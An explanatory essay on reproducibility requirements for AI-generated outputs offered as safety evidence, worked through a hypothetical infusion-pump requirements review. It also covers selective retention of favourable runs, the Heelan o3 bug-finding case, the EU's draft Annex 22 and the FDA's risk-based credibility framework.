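# Reproducibility requirements for AI-generated outputs used as safety evidence

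## AI outputs as safety evidence, and four meanings of "reproducible"

Safety evidence is any recorded fact, test result or analysis that someone offers to support a claim that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers, manufacturers and AI developers now produce some of it by using AI models to search designs for hazards, review requirements, grade tests and draft safety arguments. Reproducibility requirements are the conditions an AI output must meet so that another person can later check where it came from or obtain it again. These conditions are harder to meet with AI models than with ordinary software, because a language model can return different answers to the same question, and the company that runs the model can change or withdraw it after an engineer uses it but before an inspector asks about it.

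### Safety cases and sign-off

In many industries the evidence goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and the operator had to show how it met them. Offshore oil, railways and most recently high-rise housing followed, each after a disaster. Researchers have recently begun to write safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The paper also reports critics' objections that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger identified in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, and that there is little robust evidence that regulating this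 way works.

In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) breaks a safety case into three parts. The guidance is for makers of pumps that deliver fluids to patients at a controlled rate. A claim states a property of the system. Evidence is information that bears on the claim, and according to the FDA it can include test data, analysis and expert opinion. An argument links the two and explains why the evidence is enough. For example, the FDA lists a sticking keypad key among the causes of a wrongly entered dose. The maker might claim that a stuck key cannot lead to an overdose, and argue that the pump's software rejects any dose above a limit stored for each drug. The evidence would be the record of a test in which a technician held the key down and the pump rejected the entry.

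Sign-off is the decision by a named, accountable person or body that the evidence is sufficient to proceed. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure for its equipment projects, separates three acts that people loosely call signing off. Agreeing a document means saying that it fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows. Endorsing it means saying that it meets policy and good practice. Authorising it means accepting responsibility, which stays with the signatory even when they follow an adviser's or a regulator's advice. The ministry also expects projects to keep trying to refute their own evidence throughout a system's life, which is possible only if there is a record of that evidence.

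### An invented example: 400 requirements and an all-clear

In a hypothetical case, the manufacturer of an infusion pump has 400 written software requirements, each a sentence or two on what the pump must do. An engineer gives them to an AI reviewer, a language model instructed to look for any requirement that would let the pump deliver an overdose. The output is that none of the 400 would. The manufacturer wants to use this output in the safety case as evidence for the claim that the design controls the hazard of over-delivery.

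How much a safety case relies on an AI output depends on how the output is used. Sometimes the output is only a draft, such as a first list of hazards or a first version of the argument, which an engineer rewrites and takes responsibility for. Sometimes it is a finding that prompts a check. Suppose the output had named requirement 212, which lets a patient request an extra dose as soon as the last one ends, with no minimum wait. An engineer can read requirement 212, look for another requirement that caps the total dose, and determine whether the problem is real. The evidence is then the text of the requirements and the engineer's check, so the safety case would lose little if the run that raised the problem could not be repeated.

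Grades and verdicts are harder to set aside in this way. When a model marks 5,000 test transcripts as pass or fail, its marks determine the pass rate in the safety case, and a person has time to re-mark only a sample. An all-clear, an output that reports no problem, is even harder to check because it doesn't point to a specific requirement that the checker can look up. The checker has to either repeat the whole review or know enough about the reviewer's record to trust it when it finds nothing. The FDA recommends that a safety case include a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. The pump manufacturer's all-clear would be evidence for that argument, and if it is wrong, no later step in the safety case is guaranteed to expose the error.

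### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, turn the text so far into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding program then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. In sampling, the program picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. A token *i* with score z_i gets the probability

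p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.64 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 2. At temperature zero most systems skip the draw and simply take the top token, which is known as greedy decoding. Even the draw is only random in appearance: an algorithm generates the numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order.

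Anyone who wants to repeat a run also has to know which model ran. A model snapshot is one fixed version of the weights, but a model's name often doesn't identify a single snapshot. Schmalbach's *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility*, a software developer's guide, describes an experiment that calls a model by a name ending in "latest" in January and again in April. In March the provider pointed the name at a newer version, so the same code runs a different model in April. The provider of a hosted model runs the weights, and users reach them over a network without holding a copy. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model, store it and run it years later.

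Many AI reviewers are agents, programs in which a model can call tools such as a search or a database query and use the result to choose the next step. Small differences grow in this loop. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of one database query for records marked "active" and another for records marked "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens but return different data. In the pump review, an agent that searches the requirements for "dose" may never open the ones that use the clinical word "bolus".

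### Four things people mean by "reproducible"

"Reproducible" can mean four different things when applied to an AI output, and an output can be reproducible in any one of these senses without the other three.

Reconstruction means tracing from stored records how a conclusion came about, without running the model again. Safety regulators already work this way with laboratory studies. US rules define raw data as the records "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation" of a study's report. FDA's *Raw Data for Safety and Effectiveness Studies* (2025), guidance for makers of animal drugs, explains that the agency's reviewers use those records to confirm the report rather than rely on its summaries. They do not need to dose the animals again. Suppose the pump's manufacturer kept a full run record, meaning the files that identify the inputs, model, settings, tools and outputs of one run, but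 ran the review only once, on a hosted model that the provider has since retired. An inspector can follow the run from the requirements to the all-clear, though the calculation inside the weights stays opaque. Nobody can rerun it or find out how often the same model would have answered differently, and no second reviewer has checked the conclusion.

An exact rerun means running the same model on the same inputs and getting identical output, which is possible even with sampling on. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, gives both the same prompt and seed, and samples 40 tokens at a temperature of 0.8. With a matching software set-up and an ordinary processor, the two texts should be identical. Hosted services often fail this test even at temperature zero because of how they process requests. Suppose the pump manufacturer buys a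 sealed review tool that works like the GPT-2 demonstration. The tool achieves exact reruns but none of the other three kinds of reproducibility. It gives the same all-clear every time, but the vendor hides the prompt and intermediate steps, so nobody can reconstruct the review. When the vendor tries other seeds, 3 runs in 10 object to requirement 212, as does an engineer who checks the requirements by hand.

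Statistical agreement means that repeated runs differ in detail but give the same conclusion within a stated error rate. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue for a standard of this kind when researchers use language models to label texts. They treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible results, so a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution, even if the outputs differ. The pump manufacturer could run its review 200 times and get 200 different texts, with the all-clear in 198 of them. If it kept only the tally, nobody could reconstruct any of the runs. The 198 matching conclusions also wouldn't count as independent replications, because they all came from the same model.

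For a safety review, reproducibility should be measured by whether repeated runs reach the same conclusion. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) instead reports how close in meaning the models' answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu were, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's answers to an identical prompt averaged 0.932, and its answers to reworded versions of the same question averaged 0.962. These scores are high even though the text of the answers was not identical. They are weaker evidence that the answers reached the same conclusion, because two reviews can share nearly all their wording and still differ by one "not". The study's main analysis removed common function words before comparing answers, and many standard lists of such words include "not".

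Independent replication means that a different analyst, model or method reaches the same conclusion. Suppose the engineer closed the AI reviewer without saving anything, and a colleague then checked all 400 requirements by hand and also found none that permits an overdose. Nobody can reconstruct or rerun the first review, and a single run cannot establish an error rate. The conclusion still has support, although nearly all of that support comes from the colleague's review. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point to a parallel from before language models, in which Benoit and colleagues (2016) had crowds of online workers code political texts. No one can recruit exactly the same workers twice, but the pooled labels from different workers and platforms came close to expert judgment.

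### The established scientific terms

Scientists do not agree on the terms for these things. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, explains that in measurement science, repeatability concerns the spread among results when the same people repeat a measurement with the same equipment over a short time, as when a chemistry student does five titrations in a row. Reproducibility concerns the spread when different staff do the measurements in different laboratories. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), reproducibility means consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability means consistent results from studies that each collect their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, used these two words with their meanings swapped until it changed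 its definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

| Meaning used here | Nearest established term |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The FDA's "reconstruction" of a study from raw data; none of the R-words fits exactly |
| Exact rerun | Reproducibility (National Academies); "results reproduced" (ACM) if another team does it |
| Statistical agreement | Repeatability in measurement science; replicability as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would judge it |
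| Independent replication | "Results replicated" (ACM); robustness for Timoneda and Vallejo Vera if only the model or prompt changes |

These definitions fit AI outputs only loosely. A second reading of the same 400 requirements collects no new data, so the National Academies would not call it a replication. The definitions fit hosted models even less well. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat published software-engineering studies that had used commercial models. The attempt matched neither of ACM's definitions, partly because the models had changed and partly because the original teams had left incomplete materials. A supplier's promise that an AI review is "reproducible" therefore means very little unless the supplier defines the term.

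### Reproducible and wrong

A fixed program can give the same wrong answer every time. The standard engineering example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, records that the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded, and that both of its inertial reference systems, the units that track its motion, had failed. One was a backup for the other, but they had identical hardware and software. When a value related to horizontal speed exceeded a limit in that software, the backup stopped working, and the active unit stopped about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason.

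The same holds for statistical agreement. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a perfectly stable measure can be systematically biased and give the same wrong estimate on every run. If the pump reviewer's instructions define an overdose as a single dose above the limit, Requirement 212 will pass on every run, whatever the seed, even though it allows an unlimited series of doses that are each within the limit. It would probably pass with a second model too, if the engineer gives that model the same instructions.

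## The argument for excluding outputs that cannot be reproduced

The argument for exclusion starts from the worry that if nobody can obtain an output again, nobody can find out whether it is right. Repeatable outputs can also be wrong. The argument has four steps.

1. Someone other than the producer of a piece of safety evidence must be able to challenge it.
2. To challenge a result, that person needs either a way to derive it again or a way to check it directly.
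3. An output that allows neither rests on a single event that nobody can repeat.
4. No safety claim should therefore rest on such an output.

### Who must be able to challenge the evidence

The demand for outside challenge is hard to dispute, because the person who signs off is often not the person who did the analysis, and a model's own assurance cannot replace a check. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, notes that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for electronic safety systems, has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. Ladkin writes that a language model might claim to have met them all, but that no one would take the claim seriously. Ladkin was discussing AI-written code, but an AI reviewer's statement that it read all 400 pump requirements carefully deserves the same skepticism.

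US courts have met the same problem. A human expert in a federal court has to pass the reliability tests in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but a party can avoid those tests by submitting a machine's output without an expert. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a proposed Rule 707 that would apply the same tests to the machine. According to papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), a court might then have to decide whether the opponent and independent researchers had enough access to the program for adversarial scrutiny. The judiciary sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving it. Still, the complaints that the National Law Review lists are about scope and cost, such as the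 risk of covering routine location data, and not about whether the other side should be able to test what a machine produced.

Expert opinion looks like an exception, since the FDA accepts it as evidence and nobody can rerun an expert. But a colleague can ask the expert why requirement 212 passed, and the expert has to answer for the judgment. As Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out, a model asked to explain its reasoning just produces more output, which may not describe how it reached the answer. ("GMP" is good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines.)

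### Where the other steps need repair

"Deriving a result again" can mean an exact rerun, statistical agreement or independent replication. Reconstructing a run from its records is neither a new derivation nor a direct check, but it can be enough to refute a result. If the record shows that the agent searched for "dose" and never opened the requirements that say "bolus", the inspector has refuted the all-clear without running anything. Confirming a result takes a new derivation or a direct check, because a record can show that the model read requirement 212 but not that it judged the requirement correctly.

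The claim about a single unrepeatable event holds only where the AI reviewer has no track record, or where the record belongs to a different model or a different kind of task. Nobody can repeat yesterday's noon temperature reading in a drug storeroom, but people trust it because someone has compared the thermometer with a known standard. Someone could build a similar record for an AI reviewer by giving the same model snapshot, with the same instructions, many sets of requirements with known defects and counting the misses.

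The argument also moves rather quickly from "thin evidence" to "no evidence", since reviewers could accept the output and give it less weight. The best answer to this objection is that without reruns or a track record, anyone deciding how much less weight to give it is guessing, and the people making the guess usually want the product to ship. That is a good reason not to let a claim rest on the output alone, but it doesn't justify deleting the output from the file, where it may still be useful alongside stronger evidence.

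### Keeping the run that passed

Whoever runs the model can also choose which run to keep, and this may be the most serious reason for distrust. Take a version of the pump reviewer that objects to requirement 212 in eight runs out of ten and reports an all-clear in the other two. If each run independently has a probability p of giving an all-clear, the chance that n runs all fail to give one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one all-clear is therefore

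1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI reviewer gives an all-clear in 20% of runs, the chance of getting at least one in ten runs is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With fourteen runs, the chance exceeds 95%. Even if the reviewer gives an all-clear in only 5% of runs, ten runs will produce at least one 40% of the time. An engineer who files the all-clear and deletes the other outputs has a document that looks just like one from an honest single run.

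Even honest engineers rerun a review because the output was badly formatted, or reword the instructions because an objection seemed silly, and they stop when the result looks sensible.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices can change results in social science. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, using several wordings of the instructions, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. By picking a model and a wording, a researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. A researcher could also hide a real effect in 98.1% of cases, which is closer to what happens in a false all-clear. A reader could hardly tell the manipulated analyses from legitimate ones. Even reasonable choices made in good faith, with the best models tested, led to wrong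 conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. The percentages don't carry over to a requirements review, because in these studies a few changed labels can push a result across a threshold of statistical significance, but a requirements review involves the same freedom to choose.

Drug laboratories faced the problem of selective retesting long before language models existed. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes firms that retested a failing sample until it passed and then disregarded the failure. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. Graham (2018), an inspector of contract laboratories for the UK medicines regulator, recalls that laboratories used to respond to a failed test mainly by repeating it twice and hoping for two passes. The FDA recommends that a laboratory set the maximum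 number of retests in advance, keep to it whatever the results, and report every result.

The same remedy would work for AI reviews, and it has little to do with exact reruns. An engineer who tries ten seeds can file only the run that gave the all-clear, and an inspector who reruns the review with that seed will get the same result. If anything, the successful rerun makes the selection less likely to be suspected. Fixing the number of runs beforehand and logging all of them prevents this. Baumann and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers register the model and settings in advance and report every combination tried.

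### Later changes and accidents

Single runs also can't reliably show whether a design change worked. Suppose the reviewer objects to requirement 212, the manufacturer adds wording meant to set a minimum wait between doses, and a second run gives an all-clear. If the reviewer objects in eight runs out of ten, an objection followed by an all-clear will happen 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) even if the new wording fixes nothing. The manufacturer can address this by running the review many times before and after the change, as long as the model stays the same. It may not control that with a hosted model, because, as Drapeau notes, the provider can change the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters on its own schedule. If both the requirements and the model change between two runs, nobody can tell which change removed the objection.

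If a pump gives a patient an overdose two years after its review because of requirement 212, an accident investigator will want to know why the review missed the problem. Perhaps the agent never opened the requirement, or its instructions defined an overdose too narrowly. Perhaps it read the right text with the right definition and missed the problem by chance. The cause matters for other products, because a bad definition would have affected every pump reviewed with it. A good run record will reveal an unopened file or a bad definition, but to recognise a chance miss, the investigator needs to rerun the same model many times and count how often it misses the problem.

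Under the FDA's laboratory guidance, analysts should check their data before discarding test preparations, so that a supervisor who suspects an error, such as a wrong dilution, can check for it using the same material. When a laboratory confirms a failure, the investigation has to extend to other batches that may share the cause. A manufacturer that keeps only the final text of an AI review has discarded the equivalent of the test preparations, so it cannot investigate a suspected error in the same way.

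### Human experts also disagree

One objection is that nobody applies this standard to people. In 2009, two teams in the same English hospital trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong and scores them for severity, probability and how easily someone would notice. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) compares the results. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams did not agree on the top five. One team's total risk score was nearly four times the other's.

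If the teams searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, an overlap of 17 would imply roughly 147 possible failures (50 × 50 ÷ 17), of which each team found about a third. The true number could be higher, since some failures are hard for everyone to think of. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the lists with the trust's incident reports and found that neither team had listed omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant reports. Scores also vary. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, which covers lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, experts scored 34 failure modes on ten-point scales. For half of them, the experts' scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale.

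Drapeau argues that drug manufacturing has always relied on people like these without asking them to be deterministic. Companies train them, monitor their work and make a named person responsible for the decision.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks variation alone disqualifies evidence, but it doesn't make an unchecked AI review acceptable. Shebl and colleagues concluded that healthcare organisations should not depend solely on such an analysis to set their safety priorities, and supporters of exclusion want roughly the same restriction on AI outputs.

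Human error also doesn't show that a model would do better. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on using language models for safety arguments and concluded that none had demonstrated that the idea works. Models have improved a great deal since then, but one of the paper's points is about people: supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and nobody knows how well engineers do it. Drapeau adds that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. Without either measurement, human error is weak evidence for using a model instead.

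The hospital teams' lists were inconsistent, but together they covered about 83 failures, far more than either list alone. Runs of one model, unlike the two teams, share the same weights and are likely to miss the same failures. A second model may help less than one would hope. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors to be substantially correlated. The larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

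Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will in future have to justify not using it. That could well happen, but only after someone has made the measurements.

### Variable tests and fixed answers

Laboratories are a better precedent than human experts, because they measure how much their tests vary. Drapeau's example is the cell-based potency assay, which measures a drug's strength by its effect on living cells. Its results vary somewhat each time, but nobody bans it. Under the FDA's guidance, a laboratory may combine several measurements into one result if the written method specifies how many to take and how far apart they can be. If the measurements differ by more than that limit, the laboratory shouldn't use them.

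An AI reviewer could qualify on the same terms, with a fixed snapshot, a measured error rate and a limit on disagreement between runs. But the comparison with laboratory tests is as much an argument for exclusion as against it. A validated assay is acceptable despite its variability because other people can repeat it and know what spread to expect. An AI reviewer that ran once, on a hosted model that may have changed since, also varies, but it gives other people no reliable way to repeat the run and no measure of the expected spread.

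The guidance also gives reason not to settle disagreements between runs by majority vote. In its example, a drug's test result must lie between 90 and 110 percent. Results of 80, 85 and 105 average 90, which is within the limits even though two of the three results fail. Similarly, if 198 of 200 pump reviews give an all-clear and two name requirement 212, those two should not be dismissed as noise, because an engineer can check requirement 212 to see whether they are right.

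Fixing the seed, as the sealed review tool does, would only hide the disagreement. As Tan puts it, "repeatability is not validation", and the critics of exclusion are right about this.

The argument therefore has to be about checking, with determinism as at most a convenience. Tan's demonstration, an analysis of a wing spar (the main beam of an aircraft wing), shows how this can work. A language model wrote the program that defines the spar's shape, and the program entered the analysis only after it had passed 23 fixed checks. Whether the model would have written the same program twice made no difference. Conventional, repeatable software then calculated the stresses. The values looked favourable, but some did not count as a pass under Tan's rules because there was too little evidence that they would hold steady if the software divided the spar into smaller pieces. An engineer therefore had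 to judge the repeatable calculation, although the AI's program had needed no such review after passing its checks.

### Findings and all-clears

The most practical objection is that a rule against unrepeatable outputs would exclude reports of real hazards that models find. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives a well-documented case. Heelan, a security researcher, tested OpenAI's o3 model on code from the Linux operating system that contained a flaw Heelan had already found by hand. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, concluded 66 times that there was no bug, and raised 28 false alarms. (The published counts add up to 102.) Heelan then ran it another 100 times on a larger body of code. Only one run found the known flaw, but the output of the other runs included a report of a different, real flaw that Heelan had not known about and that has since been fixed.

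That report would fail almost any test of reproducibility. Heelan even warned that readers might not get identical results in the first experiment, because he had removed the original code file and had to regenerate it. But the flaw exists whether or not the report can be reproduced. When one connection logs off, the program frees memory that another connection may still be using, and a programmer can follow how that happens by reading the code. A programmer can check a false alarm the same way, though doing so takes time.

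Nobody could do that with one of the 66 all-clears. An all-clear from this experiment would also be very weak evidence. Even if o3 always gave an all-clear on sound code, which the false alarms make doubtful, that would be only about 1.5 times as often as on this flawed code (1 ÷ 0.66). A reader who gave the code a 50% chance of being sound should therefore raise that to about 60% at most after an all-clear. Heelan had told o3 to prefer reporting nothing over a false alarm, which may have increased the number of all-clears, and current models are much stronger than o3. But Heelan could measure the miss rate only because the flaw was already known. A reader with a single all-clear on new material can't tell whether the reviewer misses two flaws in three or one in a thousand.

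One example is enough to confirm a finding, because a finding is a claim that a problem exists. An all-clear is a claim that no such problem exists anywhere in the material. For the pump, that covers 400 requirements and the 79,800 pairs they form, because two requirements can be harmless separately and dangerous together. An engineer who has confirmed a finding no longer needs the output, but the only reason to believe an all-clear is confidence in the process that produced it. Which model ran, how many times, and how often it misses problems are therefore central to an all-clear and almost irrelevant to a confirmed finding.

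In practice, the same output often contains both findings and an all-clear. A list of twelve hazards contains twelve findings, but if a safety case presents it as the complete list, it also contains an all-clear for everything not on it. The hospital teams' lists had this problem. The failures on them may all have been worth attention, but anyone checking the lists line by line would not have noticed that an entry for omitted doses was missing.

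An engineer who dismisses a finding is also declaring something safe. If the reviewer objects to requirement 212 and the engineer decides that the requirement is harmless, the engineer should record the reason in the file, such as another requirement that caps the total dose. Otherwise the next reader has only the engineer's word. This matters more when false alarms are frequent. Heelan's first experiment produced 28 false alarms and 8 correct reports, and a tired engineer facing that ratio could easily dismiss a real problem.

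A manufacturer can sometimes break an all-clear into pieces that a person can check. For example, the manufacturer can tell the reviewer to name, for each requirement that affects the dose, the other requirement that limits it, instead of asking whether any requirement permits an overdose. An engineer can then look up all the pairs or a sample of them, though this could still miss dangerous combinations. Tan notes that for some narrow mathematical questions, a tool can supply a proof that no solution exists, which a separate program can check, though the proof is only as good as the translation of the requirement into mathematics.

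### The strongest rule the argument supports

After these repairs, the argument supports a rule like this: no safety claim should rest solely on an AI output unless someone other than the output's producer can check the conclusion directly or derive it again. Repeated runs count as deriving it again only if someone has measured how often that model, with those instructions, misses known problems. The producer must also disclose every run, including unfavorable ones.

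Excluding outputs that cannot be reproduced is much narrower than banning non-deterministic tools, as in the draft EU rule, reported by Drapeau, that would keep generative models out of critical drug manufacturing. The exclusion restricts what a claim may rest on, but engineers can still use any tool along the way. A model that never gives the same answer twice can still suggest hazards, write a program that must pass fixed tests, or draft an argument that an engineer rewrites. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already work this way, since they accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified if qualified people verify the outputs. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes automating this step with a separate program that admits a model's outputs only if they pass deterministic checks.

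Both proposals work better for findings and drafts than for all-clears. To verify the pump reviewer's all-clear, a qualified person would have to read the 400 requirements again, and the safety case could then use that person's review instead. An automatic check can confirm that every claim in a safety case links to some evidence, but not that the evidence is complete.

The rule is stricter in one respect than a ban on non-deterministic tools, because it also applies to deterministic ones. The sealed reviewer that repeats its all-clear on demand would satisfy a ban, but it fails this rule unless someone has measured how often it misses known defects. The pump's manufacturer can keep its single all-clear on file as supporting evidence, which adds to a claim without being its only basis, alongside an engineer's own review of the requirements. If one run in 200 flags a problem with requirement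 212 and an engineer confirms it, the manufacturer has to fix it, even if no later run flags it again.

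## How regulators and engineering standards treat outputs that vary

Regulators and standards bodies handle varying outputs either by excluding a class of model from important decisions or by admitting any tool but requiring more evidence as more depends on its output. European medicines inspectors have drafted an exclusion, while the FDA and the main standards for cars and aircraft set stricter requirements for higher risks.

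### The draft Annex 22

A proposed new annex to the EU rules on good manufacturing practice would keep generative models out of critical drug manufacturing. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, an inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. The July 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models that learned their function from data and are used in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model that accepts or rejects finished products would be an example.

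In critical applications, manufacturers should use only models that are both static and deterministic. A static model has frozen weights and does not learn from new data while in use. A deterministic model gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so an exact rerun must always reproduce the original output. The drafters conclude from these requirements that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications.

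That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an open-weight language model has frozen weights and can reproduce its outputs exactly in a set-up like Hydari and Iqbal's GPT-2 demonstration. Such a model could pass both tests, but the draft excludes language models by name. The reasoning fits hosted models better, since they often don't give the same output when rerun. When a provider swaps one snapshot for another, a different part of the draft requires the manufacturer to document any change to the model and decide whether to test it again.

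Even for a static, deterministic model, an expert in the process must approve acceptance criteria before testing begins, and these must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The manufacturer must keep the test data away from the people who train the model, record which data it used for testing, when and how many times, and justify excluding any data. These rules make it harder to keep only the test that passed, and none of them depends on the model being deterministic.

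They would be harder to apply to a language model, though. Drapeau points out that the buyer of a model trained on much of the web can't show that the test cases were absent from its training data. The draft also suggests that a model with very low confidence in a result should mark it "undecided", but a language model's token probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true.

The draft allows language models in non-critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit their purpose. The annex would not govern an infusion pump, which is a medical device. But suppose the same AI reviewer read 400 requirements for a machine that fills syringes in a medicines factory. If the factory started the machine relying on the reviewer's all-clear, the output would directly affect patients, and the draft would bar this use. If engineers read all 400 requirements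 themselves and used the reviewer only for suggestions, the factory could argue that the effect was indirect. So even this exclusion depends on a judgement about how much the factory relies on the output.

The draft also lets a manufacturer test a model less when a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The manufacturer then has to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual task, and keep records of the reviews. For some processes, a person may have to check every output.

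Checking every output may still not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations (departures from the approved process). Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. Bhandari and the client noticed that one site never received a high rating only after they compared several months of results by site. The tool had learned from a plant that makes sterile products, but this site did packaging. When terms the tool had learned, such as "sterile", were missing, it rated the event low or medium, even though some of those events should have been rated high. The error was consistent, so a test for determinism would not have caught it.

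### The consultation and the current status

The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, asked the regulators to allow probabilistic models and language models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It also warned that limiting critical applications to static models would hold back innovation. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from an April conference that opposition to a categorical ban on specific technologies was one of the main themes in the comments.

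At a February meeting with industry, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and said it expected the final document to be published by the end of the year. Industry associations repeated the request to allow language models in critical uses. The regulators said they were listening but had no position yet.

The EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session on the first day and a closed review by the drafting group on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes the purpose as gathering evidence on guardrails, meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors, as part of a possible risk-based approach. The EMA asked the experts about uses with "low detectability of deficiencies but a high impact on the patient", a description that fits a false all-clear. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination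 of guardrails and human oversight is enough. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics, so more people in the open session probably argued for admitting these models than against.

The exclusion remains the published position. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, and no final text appears to have come out by early December. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, before publication. That date could slip. The same plan also scheduled a final text of Annex 15, on qualification and validation, for that quarter, but GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026) reports that the agency has moved its publication from December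 2026 to April 2028.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, does not exclude any type of model. According to Drapeau, it differs from ordinary validation because a company has to show that a model's output is credible for one defined use, instead of validating the whole system. The guidance does not apply to pump software, but the AI reviewer is a convenient example for illustrating its seven steps.

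1. State the question that the model will help to answer. Here, it is whether any of the 400 requirements permits an overdose.
2. Define the context of use, which is what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question. For example, the AI reviewer reads all 400 requirements, and an engineer separately reads those that affect the dose.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
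4. Write a plan for showing that the output is credible in this context. The manufacturer might plan to test the reviewer on requirements with known defects and set the highest miss rate it will accept.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and explain any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The third step determines how much work the later steps involve. Influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and consequence is the harm that a wrong decision could do. In the FDA's manufacturing example, a model checks how much of an injectable drug is in each vial. A wrong volume could mean a wrong dose, so the consequence is serious. But the factory also measures a sample of vials from every batch before release, which reduces the model's influence and therefore the risk.

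If the AI model's all-clear is the only evidence that the pump's requirements are safe, the model's influence is as high as it can be, and an error could lead to a fatal overdose. A separate review by an engineer would lower the model's influence but not the consequence of an error. If the model falls short at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model or give up the proposed use. An output that varies is acceptable if the company can show that the variation doesn't matter for the question the model is being used to answer.

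This approach relies on the company's own description of the other evidence. A manufacturer that writes "an engineer also reviews the requirements" gets a lower risk rating even if the engineer only glances at the all-clear and agrees. An exclusion is cruder, but an inspector can apply it by finding out what kind of model the company used.

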